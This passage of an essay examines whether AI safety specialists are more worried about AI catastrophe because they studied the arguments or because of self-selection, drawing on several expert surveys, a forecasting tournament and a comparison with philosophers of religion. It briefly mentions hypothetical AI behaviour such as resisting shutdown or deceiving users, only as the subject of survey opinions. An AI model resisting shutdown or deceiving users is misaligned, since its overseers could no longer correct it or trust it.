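| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
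| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The last statement is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and it divided the groups least. Just over half of all respondents agreed with it, although 63% barely knew the term. The groups disagreed much more about whether existing methods can produce AGI. A researcher who thinks those methods cannot produce it can accept that a superhuman machine would resist being switched off and still see no reason to worry, so teaching her the term "instrumental convergence" would not remove the disagreement.

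### How strong is the link?

The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Knowledge of the term statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The sample was 111 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.4.

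Some of the differences look larger as percentages. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest.

These comparisons pool the safety researchers with everyone else, and a few people with extreme answers can create most of a weak correlation. Suppose the seven safety researchers rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence at 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged about 1.2. That gap would produce a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.2 across the whole sample, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's worry. The overall correlation would then mostly reflect the undisputed fact that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and are worried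 about AI.

Some of the link might remain if the safety researchers were excluded. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and 15% of them, or four people, agreed that we can always turn AI off. None of the four can have been a safety researcher, because even one who agreed would have pushed that group's average above 1.29. If all seven safety researchers knew the term, then four of the other 19 agreed, which is about a fifth and half the rate among people who knew the term less well. Nineteen people are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the difference is in the direction Field suggests.

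### Does technical knowledge reassure?

Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning than the others. A sceptic could argue that if people dismiss the risk because they haven't studied AI safety, perhaps others fear it because they haven't studied enough machine learning.

The evidence for this is no better than the evidence for Field's version. The difference was small, and it was clearest on harder terms such as Markov random fields, which people working on today's chatbots can easily do without. The AI Impacts survey is a larger test, with respondents ranging from doctoral students to people with decades in the field. Overall, 58% gave at least a 5% chance that AI able to do every task better than people would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. The share was 54% among those with five or more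 years in their field, 51% with ten or more and 48% with twenty or more. It did not fall in the same way with professional standing, as measured by citations. Researchers with over 100 citations were slightly above the overall figure, at 62%, and those with over 10,000 were very close to it, at 56%.

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. Researchers who have been in the field longer do seem slightly less concerned, but those who entered it twenty years ago also differ from recent arrivals in age and in what drew them to AI. Many of them began when AI could do very little, and have since heard several rounds of excited predictions. That experience may have taught them to be rightly skeptical of hype, or it may have made them slow to notice that the technology now works.

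Everyday familiarity with AI may have yet another effect. The same paper cites a 2023 poll of American voters in which the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than those who hadn't. The AI researchers had far more experience of AI than either group, but they were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it.

### Vocabulary and understanding

People can understand an idea without knowing the term for it, as Field's own table shows. Anyone who trains a model by reducing its average error on a set of examples is applying empirical risk minimisation, the principle behind most machine learning. Yet 43% of these experts had never heard of the phrase or had only heard of it, and it would be unreasonable to conclude that they don't know how to train a model.

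The same may be true of the safety terms. A researcher might have worked out that a machine may have reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't carry out its task once it is off, without having met the phrase "instrumental convergence". A newcomer can pick up the phrase in an afternoon on a forum and be unable to say when the argument would fail.

Knowledge of specialist vocabulary also reflects whom a person has been listening to. "Coherent extrapolated volition" comes from a 2004 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist movement, and few people encounter the phrase outside that movement or the AI safety community. Asking whether someone knows it therefore partly measures whether they have spent time in those circles. People who have spent time there may be more worried because they learned something, because their friends are worried, or because they were already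 worried when they arrived.

Homeopaths make remedies by "potentisation", diluting a substance again and again, and "succussion", shaking it vigorously at each step. People who know both words are probably much more likely to believe in homeopathy than the average chemist is, but the chemist's scepticism doesn't come from not knowing them. People who know terms from epidemiology are probably also more likely to support vaccination, and in that case the knowledge is a good reason for the belief. Vocabulary and belief would be correlated in both cases, so we can't use the correlation to tell which one AI safety resembles.

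A better questionnaire would test understanding directly. Respondents could state the strongest argument for catastrophic risk and the best objection to it, and people on both sides could mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. If researchers who explained both well were more worried than those who explained them badly, it would be harder to dismiss the difference as an effect of belonging to the AI risk community.

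### The reading experiment

Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated the nine statements, read one short passage that the survey software picked at random, and then rated the statements again.

Each of the four groups read a different passage. The first was from an essay by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, that explains why a machine might pursue the wrong goal. The second was from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies. The third was a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, used for comparison, was a *WIRED* news story about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

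Afterwards, answers moved slightly towards concern overall, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Answers changed about as much after the news story as after the warnings. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, though it did not clearly change their views either.

This does not support the idea that sceptics would worry if they heard the arguments. It is only weak evidence against the idea, because the experiment could have missed a real effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading to the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from less than five minutes of reading. Asking people before and after the reading, which Kahan's team avoided, makes the test somewhat more sensitive but also encourages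 people to repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

We also don't know how many respondents were new to the arguments. Someone who had read Russell years ago would have learned little from an excerpt, whatever she thought of it. The 24 or so who dropped out may also have included people who found the reading boring or annoying.

### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field tentatively concludes that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. In support, Field notes that 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Just as nearly everyone thinks airlines should be concerned about bird strikes, people can agree that researchers should be concerned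 about a danger without being very worried about it themselves.

Field's other explanation for the small effect of the readings is that people have robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. If reading the arguments doesn't change researchers' worldviews, unfamiliarity can't be the main reason they are sceptical. Both explanations could still be partly true, because a worldview might stay the same after five minutes with an excerpt but change after a year of study.

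Some respondents disagreed with the premises. When asked what was implausible about the passages, one complained of naive extrapolation from a graph and argued that the same reasoning would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Another wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Field selected these comments, so they don't show how common such objections were, but both respondents had just read the argument and gave a reason for rejecting it.

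A question in the AI Impacts survey suggests the same thing. It first summarized Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. Many researchers, then, can accept that the central argument describes a real and difficult problem without sharing the specialists' sense of urgency.

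### Researchers who have thought about it more

The AI Impacts survey had about 25 times as many respondents as Field's, and it asked them how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines rather than testing their vocabulary. On the questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought little.

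The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a few more round answers of 10% can again shift the median a long way. Across the three versions of the question, between 41% and 51% of all respondents gave at least 10%. Grace and colleagues also warn that people who think a lot about a topic may do so because it already concerns them. A researcher could also have thought a lot about the subject without reading any papers by safety specialists.

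Another table in the paper, which shows a far larger gap, contains an error. All respondents had divided 100% between five possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. According to the table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the next table gives a median of 5% for that outcome in both groups. That means at least half of each group answered 5% or less, so 71% of one group can't have answered more than 10%.

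The preprint and the journal version contain the same contradiction, but the survey's overall result shows that the 71% is the figure to distrust. Of the 2,704 people who answered, 38%, or about 1,030, gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. If the 71% were correct, 790 of them would have come from the 1,113 who had thought a lot about the subject, and another 211 from the 621 who had thought little about it. That would leave fewer than 30 among the roughly 970 who had given it a moderate amount of thought, a rate of about 3%. It is hard to believe that this group was less than a tenth as likely to be worried as those who had thought little about the subject.

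The table most likely swaps two numbers. Among those who had thought a lot, it gives 41% as the share who put more than a 10% chance on an extremely *good* outcome. If 41% belongs to the bad outcome and 71% to the good one, the rate for the people in between works out at 37%, which falls between 34% and 41%. The medians then fit as well, provided that "greater than 10%" includes people who answered exactly 10%, and elsewhere the paper does not distinguish between more than 10% and 10% or more. The swap is an inference from the printed figures, but it should be easy to check, because the anonymised data are public and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduced open-source code for analysing them.

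Until someone makes that check, it is better to use the medians than the 71%. If the swap is right, researchers who had thought a lot were slightly more likely than the others to take an extremely bad outcome seriously (41% against 34%), and about as likely to take an extremely good one seriously (71% against 68%). Their median for an extremely good outcome was higher (15% against 10%). They seem to expect AI to matter more, for better or worse, rather than simply to fear it more.

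### Two earlier surveys

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, when far fewer people took AI risk seriously. They asked how likely human-level machine intelligence was to have an extremely bad long-run effect, which they described as an existential catastrophe. The average answer was 24% among participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, one of them about its risks, and 18% among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. It was 8% among highly cited AI researchers and 6% among members of a Greek AI association.

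The people most likely to know the risk arguments were thus the most worried, by a factor of about three. But they had chosen to travel to conferences where those arguments were on the programme, so it is not surprising that they were more worried than other researchers. Bostrom and Müller had each helped to organise one of the meetings. The groups were also small, with 170 respondents in total and only 29 of the highly cited researchers.

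A larger survey from 2019, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), found much less. It covered 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. It asked some of them how familiar they were with AI safety research, from 0 (had never heard of it) to 4 (might have worked on it). Only 3% chose 0, and 15% chose 4. The survey then asked whether society should prioritise such research more or less than it does now, from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more).

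Each step up in familiarity went with a 0.1-point increase in priority, so a researcher who had worked on AI safety would be expected to score only 0.4 points higher than one who had never heard of it. The result was not statistically significant once the team corrected for the number of tests it had run. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, half the size of Field's. The gap between men and other respondents was larger, with men scoring nearly half a point lower. This resembles the white male effect in American studies of other hazards.

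The link was weaker than one might expect, given that people who work on a subject usually think it deserves more money. Zhang and colleagues probably weakened it by defining AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which covers a great deal of ordinary engineering. Someone who had spent years stopping image classifiers from confusing cats with dogs in poor light could fairly claim to be very familiar with AI safety without ever having thought about extinction. Familiarity more clearly predicted whether researchers wanted institutions to discuss the ethical implications of risky work before publishing it, with those who knew the field better more likely to want this.

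### What a correlation at one moment can show

In these surveys, many researchers who had considered the subject at length were still fairly calm, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't be the only reason researchers are sceptical. If the two numbers in the AI Impacts table were swapped, 59% of the researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also much closer to their colleagues' 5% than to the 25% that AI safety leaders gave in 2026, though the questions differed.

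But a survey taken once can't show whether studying the arguments raises concern, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 have read the literature on AI risk. The readers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% on average, and the others put it at 5%. Perhaps everyone started at 5% and the reading doubled the readers' estimates. Perhaps the 200 already believed 10%, read the literature because they were worried, and didn't change their minds. Or perhaps they started at 20%, read it because they were alarmed, and became less worried. All three cases would produce the same survey results, and to tell them apart, someone would have had to ask the 200 for their estimates before they started reading.

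## Could self-selection alone make specialists more worried than everyone else?

If only people who are already alarmed go to work on AI risk, specialists will be more worried than everyone else, even if studying the subject never changes anyone's mind. A simple calculation shows that self-selection alone could easily produce a gap as large as the one in the surveys.

### A field in which nobody learns anything

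The arithmetic is easier with odds than with percentages. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, and a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is −4.60 for 1% and −2.20 for 10%. On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% is about as big a change as moving from 10% to 18%, because both roughly double the odds.

In a hypothetical large population, first impressions of the risk follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, with a median of 1% and a standard deviation of 2. About two-thirds of people then start between 0.14% and 7%. Everyone who starts above 10% enters the field, and no one else does.

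The 10% threshold for entering the field is 2.40 above the population's median in log-odds, or 1.2 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 11.5% of people are above that point. Half of these entrants are more worried than the median entrant, so she is in the top 5.8% of the population, about 1.575 standard deviations above its median. Her log-odds are −4.60 + (2 × 1.575) = −1.45, a probability of about 19%. By the same method, the median person who stays out is 0.145 standard deviations below the population's median, at about 0.75%. The median specialist's estimate is therefore about 25 times the median estimate among everyone else, even though none of the specialists has learned anything.

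| Lowest estimate at which people enter | Share who enter | Median of those who enter | Median of those who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 3.7% | 0.26% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% | 0.60% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 19% | 0.75% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 32% | 0.87% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 62% | 0.97% |

A higher threshold makes the field smaller and more worried but hardly affects the people outside it. If first impressions varied less, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, fewer than 1% of people would pass the 10% threshold, and their median would be 12%.

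Some people join the field for reasons unrelated to worry, such as interesting problems or a friend who works there. If they made up half of the entrants, the field's median estimate would still be 11%. The chance of entering could also rise gradually with worry instead of jumping at a threshold. If doubling the odds a person gives to catastrophe doubled their chance of entering, the median entrant would put the probability at 36%. If it took a fourfold rise in those odds to double the chance of entering, the median would be only 7%, so a weak link between worry and entry would produce a much smaller gap.

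Selection can even hide the effect of learning when learning makes people less worried. If every specialist who passed the 10% threshold for entering the field then studied the subject and halved their estimated odds of catastrophe, their median would fall from 19% to between 10% and 11%, still about 14 times the median outside the field.

The model's figures are invented, but a standard deviation of 2 is reasonable. The middle half of the machine learning researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave answers from 1% to 25%, and a normal distribution whose middle half spanned that range would have a standard deviation of about 2.6. We can also do a simpler calculation without assuming a normal distribution. The upper quartile of the researchers' answers was 25%, so the median among the more worried half was also 25%. AI safety leaders gave the same median in 2026, though to a somewhat different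 question. Selecting the more worried half of an ordinary research conference would therefore be enough to produce a group about as worried as AI safety leaders.

This shows only that selection could produce the gap. The model leaves out everything that happens to people after they join, including what they read, whom they talk to, and whether the ones who become less worried leave. It also doesn't explain where people's first impressions come from. A student who is alarmed by a book about AI catastrophe and then applies for a job in the field would count as selected, although the book changed her mind.

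### Every group has been filtered

Self-selection may also shape the less worried groups, so we can't assume they are a neutral standard for judging the specialists. People who see little danger in AI may be more willing to take a job building more capable systems, while an engineer who expects those systems to kill everyone has an obvious reason to refuse it.

Suppose an AI company in the model can recruit only people whose first impression is below 1%. Its staff would have a median of 0.26%, and the specialists' median of 19% would be over 70 times as high. The population's true median, 1%, would lie between the two. Someone who judged the specialists by comparing them with the company's staff would conclude that the specialists were badly biased and miss that the staff were biased too.

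Real companies are less uniform than that. Some people join them because they are worried and want to influence how the technology develops, and several of the company employees who have given public estimates put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. A company may therefore attract more worried people to its safety team and less worried people to its sales team.

Self-selection can also affect superforecasters. A generalist who looks into AI and concludes that it has a 30% chance of ending civilisation may stop forecasting elections and work on AI safety instead. Her estimate would then no longer count towards the superforecasters' average, though it might count towards the specialists'. The superforecasters' average would fall, so they can look more sceptical without any of the remaining forecasters having changed their minds. Nobody knows how many people have made this move. The number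 is probably small, but groups of superforecasters are also small, so a few departures could shift the average.

### What selection says about the truth

Suppose twenty people in an office notice an odd smell, and the three who think it is gas go to look for a leak. Anyone who interviewed those three would find that they all believed there was a leak. A sceptic could correctly point out that they had believed this before they started looking, but he would learn nothing from this about whether there was gas in the building.

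If self-selection explained the entire gap in worry between AI safety specialists and everyone else, outsiders would lose one reason to share the specialists' worry, but they would not gain a reason to think the danger was small. Suppose three of the twenty people in an office smell gas and go looking for a leak. A colleague who already knows that three people smelled gas learns nothing more from hearing that the searchers believe there is a leak, but she would learn a lot if they came back with a reading from a gas detector. The people who were alarmed early about AI may also have been quicker than others to see a real problem, in which case selection would have gathered the better judges in one place.

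### The philosophers of religion

Philosophers have a similar dispute about specialists in the philosophy of religion. In the first PhilPapers survey, a poll of professional philosophers, 72% of these specialists were theists, compared with 12% of other philosophers. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) lists this result with two later surveys that found 73% against 24% and 61% against 15%. The pattern was still present in the second PhilPapers survey in 2020, when 69.5% of the specialists accepted or leaned towards theism, while about 67% of all respondents accepted or leaned towards atheism, according to the essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*

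Believers can argue that the people who know the arguments for God best are the ones who find them convincing, and atheists can reply that believers are the ones who choose to study God. To investigate this, Helen De Cruz recruited philosophers of religion through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, asked them why they had chosen the subject and how their beliefs had changed, and analysed 139 responses.

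Many already held their beliefs before they specialised. Explaining their choice of field, 43.9% cited religious upbringing or identity, while 33.1% mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions. Only 7.2%, all of them Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their views. One Catholic explained that philosophy deepened his faith by calling it into question.

Some respondents also changed their beliefs, with 17 losing their religious faith, often as undergraduates, and 13 going the other way. One began to lose his faith while reading David Hume's *Dialogues* at university. Another started as an atheist, decided that his first impression of the arguments had been too simple, and slowly came to believe in God. Without any conversions, the sample would have contained four more believers, so conversions can't explain why theists are so common in the field. Selection seems to explain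 nearly all of the gap in belief with other philosophers.

These counts don't show that studying the philosophy of religion tends to weaken belief, because there were more believers to convert to begin with. Rasmussen (2022) makes this point in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?* and calculates that 17 of the 85 theists, or 20%, lost their belief. But 85 is the number of theists at the time of the survey, and the calculation needs the number who started as theists. De Cruz's figures imply that this was about 91, which makes the rate 19%. They also imply that about 34 people started as atheists or agnostics, of whom 13, or 38%, became believers. Non-believers in this sample were therefore about twice as likely to convert as believers, even though the total number of believers fell.

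Neither rate is precise, because the numbers are small, some respondents' beliefs fitted no category, and everyone was recalling their own past. De Cruz expected philosophers to understate the influence of their upbringing, since they like to think that arguments persuade them. The survey also missed anyone who lost their faith and then left the subject, so the true rate of loss could be higher.

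De Cruz then asked whether learning all this should make a philosopher less confident. She used a test from the philosopher Katia Vavova, who argues that people should revise a belief when learning about its origins gives them a good independent reason to think they are mistaken. By this test, a Christian philosopher who realises that his upbringing led him to the subject has no such reason, unless Christians are worse at philosophy than other people. De Cruz concluded that self-selection alone was not a compelling reason to revise one's philosophical views.

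That conclusion applies to the specialist, who knows the arguments and can check them again. Someone who hasn't studied the arguments may rely instead on how many specialists believe in God. Learning that most of those specialists believed before they started studying makes that number much weaker evidence.

De Cruz was more troubled by the topics a self-selected field neglects. Most philosophers of religion come from a Christian or formerly Christian culture, and they have written a lot about the Trinity but very little about equally complex Jain or Mormon ideas. She also warned that people surrounded by like-minded peers may assume the wider profession agrees with them.

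AI safety resembles philosophy of religion in that a small group of specialists knows a set of arguments much better than the surrounding profession does, and is much more likely to accept the conclusion. In both cases the wider profession may also be a selected group. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that religious students may avoid philosophy because it seems hostile to them, which would make philosophers as a whole less religious for reasons unrelated to the arguments, though the essay offers no data on how often this happens. Anyone who dismisses the theism of philosophers of religion as self-selection but treats the worry of AI safety specialists as expert opinion, or does the reverse, needs to explain the difference.

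AI safety differs from philosophy of religion, however. Many philosophers of religion acquired their faith in childhood, long before they read any philosophy. Hardly anyone is raised to worry about misaligned AI, so people who enter the field already worried have usually picked up the worry from something they read or heard as teenagers or adults. Some of the selection in AI safety may therefore be learning that happened earlier. That learning may have been poor, from a frightening film or a persuasive friend, but it was more closely related to the subject than a religious upbringing is to the philosophical arguments for God's existence.

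The evidence also changes faster in AI. Researchers can test whether current systems deceive their users or resist correction, and some forecasts about AI can be checked within a year or two. A specialist who entered the field because of a mistaken first impression has more chances to discover the mistake than a philosopher weighing centuries-old arguments. First impressions should therefore matter less over time, provided that specialists notice contrary evidence and that those who change their minds are still included in surveys.

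### Who answers the surveys?

People choose whether to answer a survey as well as which field to enter, so the figures for machine learning researchers could be too high or too low even before any comparison with specialists. For the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 15% of the people contacted through them responded.

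The team took several steps to attract people who didn't already care about the subject. In a pilot, it offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. Payment raised the response rate substantially, so the team then offered it to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team sent up to five reminders.

In the survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. If 17% of the researchers who held that view answered the survey, compared with 13% of the others, the true share would be about 51%, and the median would be close to dropping below 5%. If the rates were 21% and 11%, the true share would be about 42%. A fairly small difference in willingness to answer could therefore make a minority view look like a majority one. But for the true share to be as low as 10%, worried researchers would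 have to be about twelve times as likely to answer as the rest, and nothing about the invitation makes that plausible.

Some critics had declined to take part or regretted doing so. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who refused after reading the questions. He objected that many questions came from the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and that some told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted answering the survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she generally does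 when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those eager to share their opinions, and noted that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences.

Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, replied to critics in a piece AI Impacts published in October 2025. She pointed out that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so hardly anyone can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have put the risk below 5%, the share putting it at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%. That is an extreme assumption, since those people could see only the first three pages and extinction first appeared on the third.

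Grace accepted that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but argued that there were too few of them to matter. At most about a tenth of respondents were particularly interested in the subject. Even if all of them had put the risk at 5% or more, 53% of the other respondents would have done the same. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median for extinction or disempowerment, 5%, as the whole sample. This makes it very unlikely that people with strong worries about AI produced the result, though it doesn't rule out a milder bias among people who are vaguely uneasy about AI and willing to say so.

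Other biases were smaller or worked in the opposite direction. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so a survey without this bias would have found slightly more worry. Researchers in industry and in universities both gave median estimates of at least 5%.

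Dietterich's complaint about the wording is separate from self-selection, because a leading question affects even a representative sample. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents were asked about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned. But the way a question is asked can change the answers enormously. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. Grace replied that only one study had found this effect, and that people who think "one in a million" would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. The second point is persuasive when applied to machine learning specialists, who use probabilities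 at work, but nobody seems to have run the same experiment on them.

Scientific American also reported that some researchers suspected AI Impacts' funding had influenced the questions. The group has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which are part of or close to the effective altruism movement. Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. In the 2025 reply she added that funding for this kind of work was easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went on paying respondents to reduce bias.

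It would be odd to spend around $100,000 reducing a bias that a funder wanted, but funding could still affect which surveys exist. Donors who care about extinction pay for surveys that ask about it, while researchers who worry more about discrimination or surveillance may have no comparable sponsor. Respondents could answer honestly, and extinction could still get more attention than most of them would have given it. The surveys would then still be useful for measuring opinions about extinction, but not for measuring how high a priority respondents consider it.

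Grace suggested measuring the remaining bias by paying some people much more than $50. If a randomly chosen group were offered $500 each, more of its reluctant members would presumably answer. A lower median in that group than in the $50 group would suggest that reluctant researchers are less worried and the published figures are too high.

### How to separate learning from selection

The most direct way to test this is to ask people for their estimates before they study the subject and again years later. If selection explains everything, future specialists will already be more worried than their classmates at the first interview, and the gap will not grow. If learning explains everything, the two groups will start out alike and separate afterwards. The first interview has to come before people encounter the arguments. If it came on their first day in a job, the effect of alarming material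 they had read over the summer would be mistaken for selection.

Researchers would also have to keep surveying people who leave the field. Suppose ten students enter it putting the risk at 20%, and after three years five have risen to 30% and five have fallen to 10% and gone to work elsewhere. A survey of those still in the field would show a rise from 20% to 30%, although the average for the original ten would still be 20%.

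Repeated interviews would also test the selection model. First impressions depend partly on chance, such as a bad mood or an eloquent friend, and people chosen for an extreme first answer usually give a less extreme one when asked again. If half of the variation in the model's first impressions were due to chance, the entrants' median would drop from 19% to about 5% without any new evidence. If specialists' median instead stayed at 19% for years, there would have to be a further explanation. Perhaps their dispositions are very stable, their reading or colleagues keep their concern high, or the people whose worry faded have left.

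Random exposure deals with selection more cleanly. Kahan's nanotechnology study and Field's reading experiment both used it, but each gave people only a few minutes of reading. A training programme with 200 suitable applicants and 100 places could draw lots, then ask all 200 for their estimates before the course and a year after. Only chance would separate the two groups, so any difference beyond sampling error would be an effect of the programme. The result would apply only to people who wanted to take the course, and sceptics might react differently. It also wouldn't show whether good arguments or enthusiastic company had changed people's minds. Comparing several versions of the course, including one taught by critics, would help with that.

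Sceptics rarely volunteer to spend a year reading about AI catastrophe, but employers can assign people to subjects they didn't choose. A newspaper might move a sports reporter to the AI desk, an insurer might ask an actuary to price AI disasters, and a government might post a diplomat to negotiations on AI safety. If these people ended up about as worried as career specialists, it would be hard to attribute the specialists' concern to self-selection. If most of them studied the subject thoroughly and kept their estimates of the risk near 1%, self-selection would look much more important.

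Such assignments are seldom truly random, since managers like to give a job to someone who wants it. New arrivals may also get most of their briefings from the AI safety community, and would then learn its assumptions along with the facts. The best place to test the effect is probably a civil service that rotates its staff on a fixed schedule. It could ask each official for an estimate of the risk in the first and last week of a posting, at almost no cost.

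## Do people change their minds when they study the arguments?

Nobody seems to have questioned officials before and after a posting, but the Forecasting Research Institute has done something similar with forecasters. In two studies it asked people how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, had them argue for weeks with people who disagreed, and then asked again. Most barely changed their estimates. People do sometimes change their minds about AI by a lot, but they usually attribute this to events rather than to losing an argument.

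### Four months of paid argument

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explains its design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of The 80,000 Hours Podcast.

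Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each group had to deal with the other's reasoning. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing about five million words in total.

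The organisers rewarded persuasion by paying cash to the participants whose comments their teammates voted most useful. They also paid for accurate short-run forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The organisers could not reward accuracy on questions about extinction by 2100, so participants gave their own estimates unpaid and earned money by predicting what superforecasters and specialists would answer.

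At the start, the median AI specialist gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, these estimates had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

When the specialists' figure fell from 6% to 3%, the gap between the two groups more than halved, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. But the specialists' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start, and the superforecasters had become slightly less worried after months of hearing the case for worry. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he wouldn't put much weight on the convergence. News about AI safety during those months may have reassured the specialists, and the participants' answers were not independent,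 because they had been discussing the question together.

The specialists' median could also have fallen because of who dropped out. About 51% of the specialists left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried specialists were the most likely to leave, the median would drop without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that the dropouts distorted the final figures, because he thinks they would not have revised their forecasts much. That would mean the tournament missed little persuasion, but the median could still have fallen because worried specialists left.

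### Who took part, and how they argued

About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Those figures cover specialists in every hazard, not just AI, and don't distinguish people who went to one meetup from people who run them. Still, the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters was partly between people with different social connections. Karger calls the specialists a convenience sample. The team contacted laboratories, companies and think tanks, asked its own contacts to pass on the invitation, and chose from about 500 applicants.

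The superforecasters had selected themselves too. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the specialists were wrong about these risks. Their absence would make the remaining superforecasters look more worried than superforecasters in general. Some very worried specialists may also have stayed away, preferring to work on the dangers rather than spend dozens of hours forecasting them.

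Karger followed the discussions as they happened, and found some excellent and others childish. In some exchanges, a specialist would cite the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* gives his personal estimates of existential risks. A superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they would get no further. In other exchanges, one person pointed out a fact the other had forgotten, and the other revised their forecast.

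Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. In his account, quoted in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The Extinction Tournament*, he said he could not get sceptics to look closely enough at recent progress in AI to see why he disagreed with them. He also blamed himself for arriving without a prepared answer to the view that the recent advances were hype. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, the rationalist movement's main forum, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people held that view.

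In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), argue that the stalemate is easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed than if they weighed each clue impartially and adjusted their estimates to fit. They suggest that participants did this more freely on questions where they could never be shown to be wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those believers also overestimated how worried other people were.

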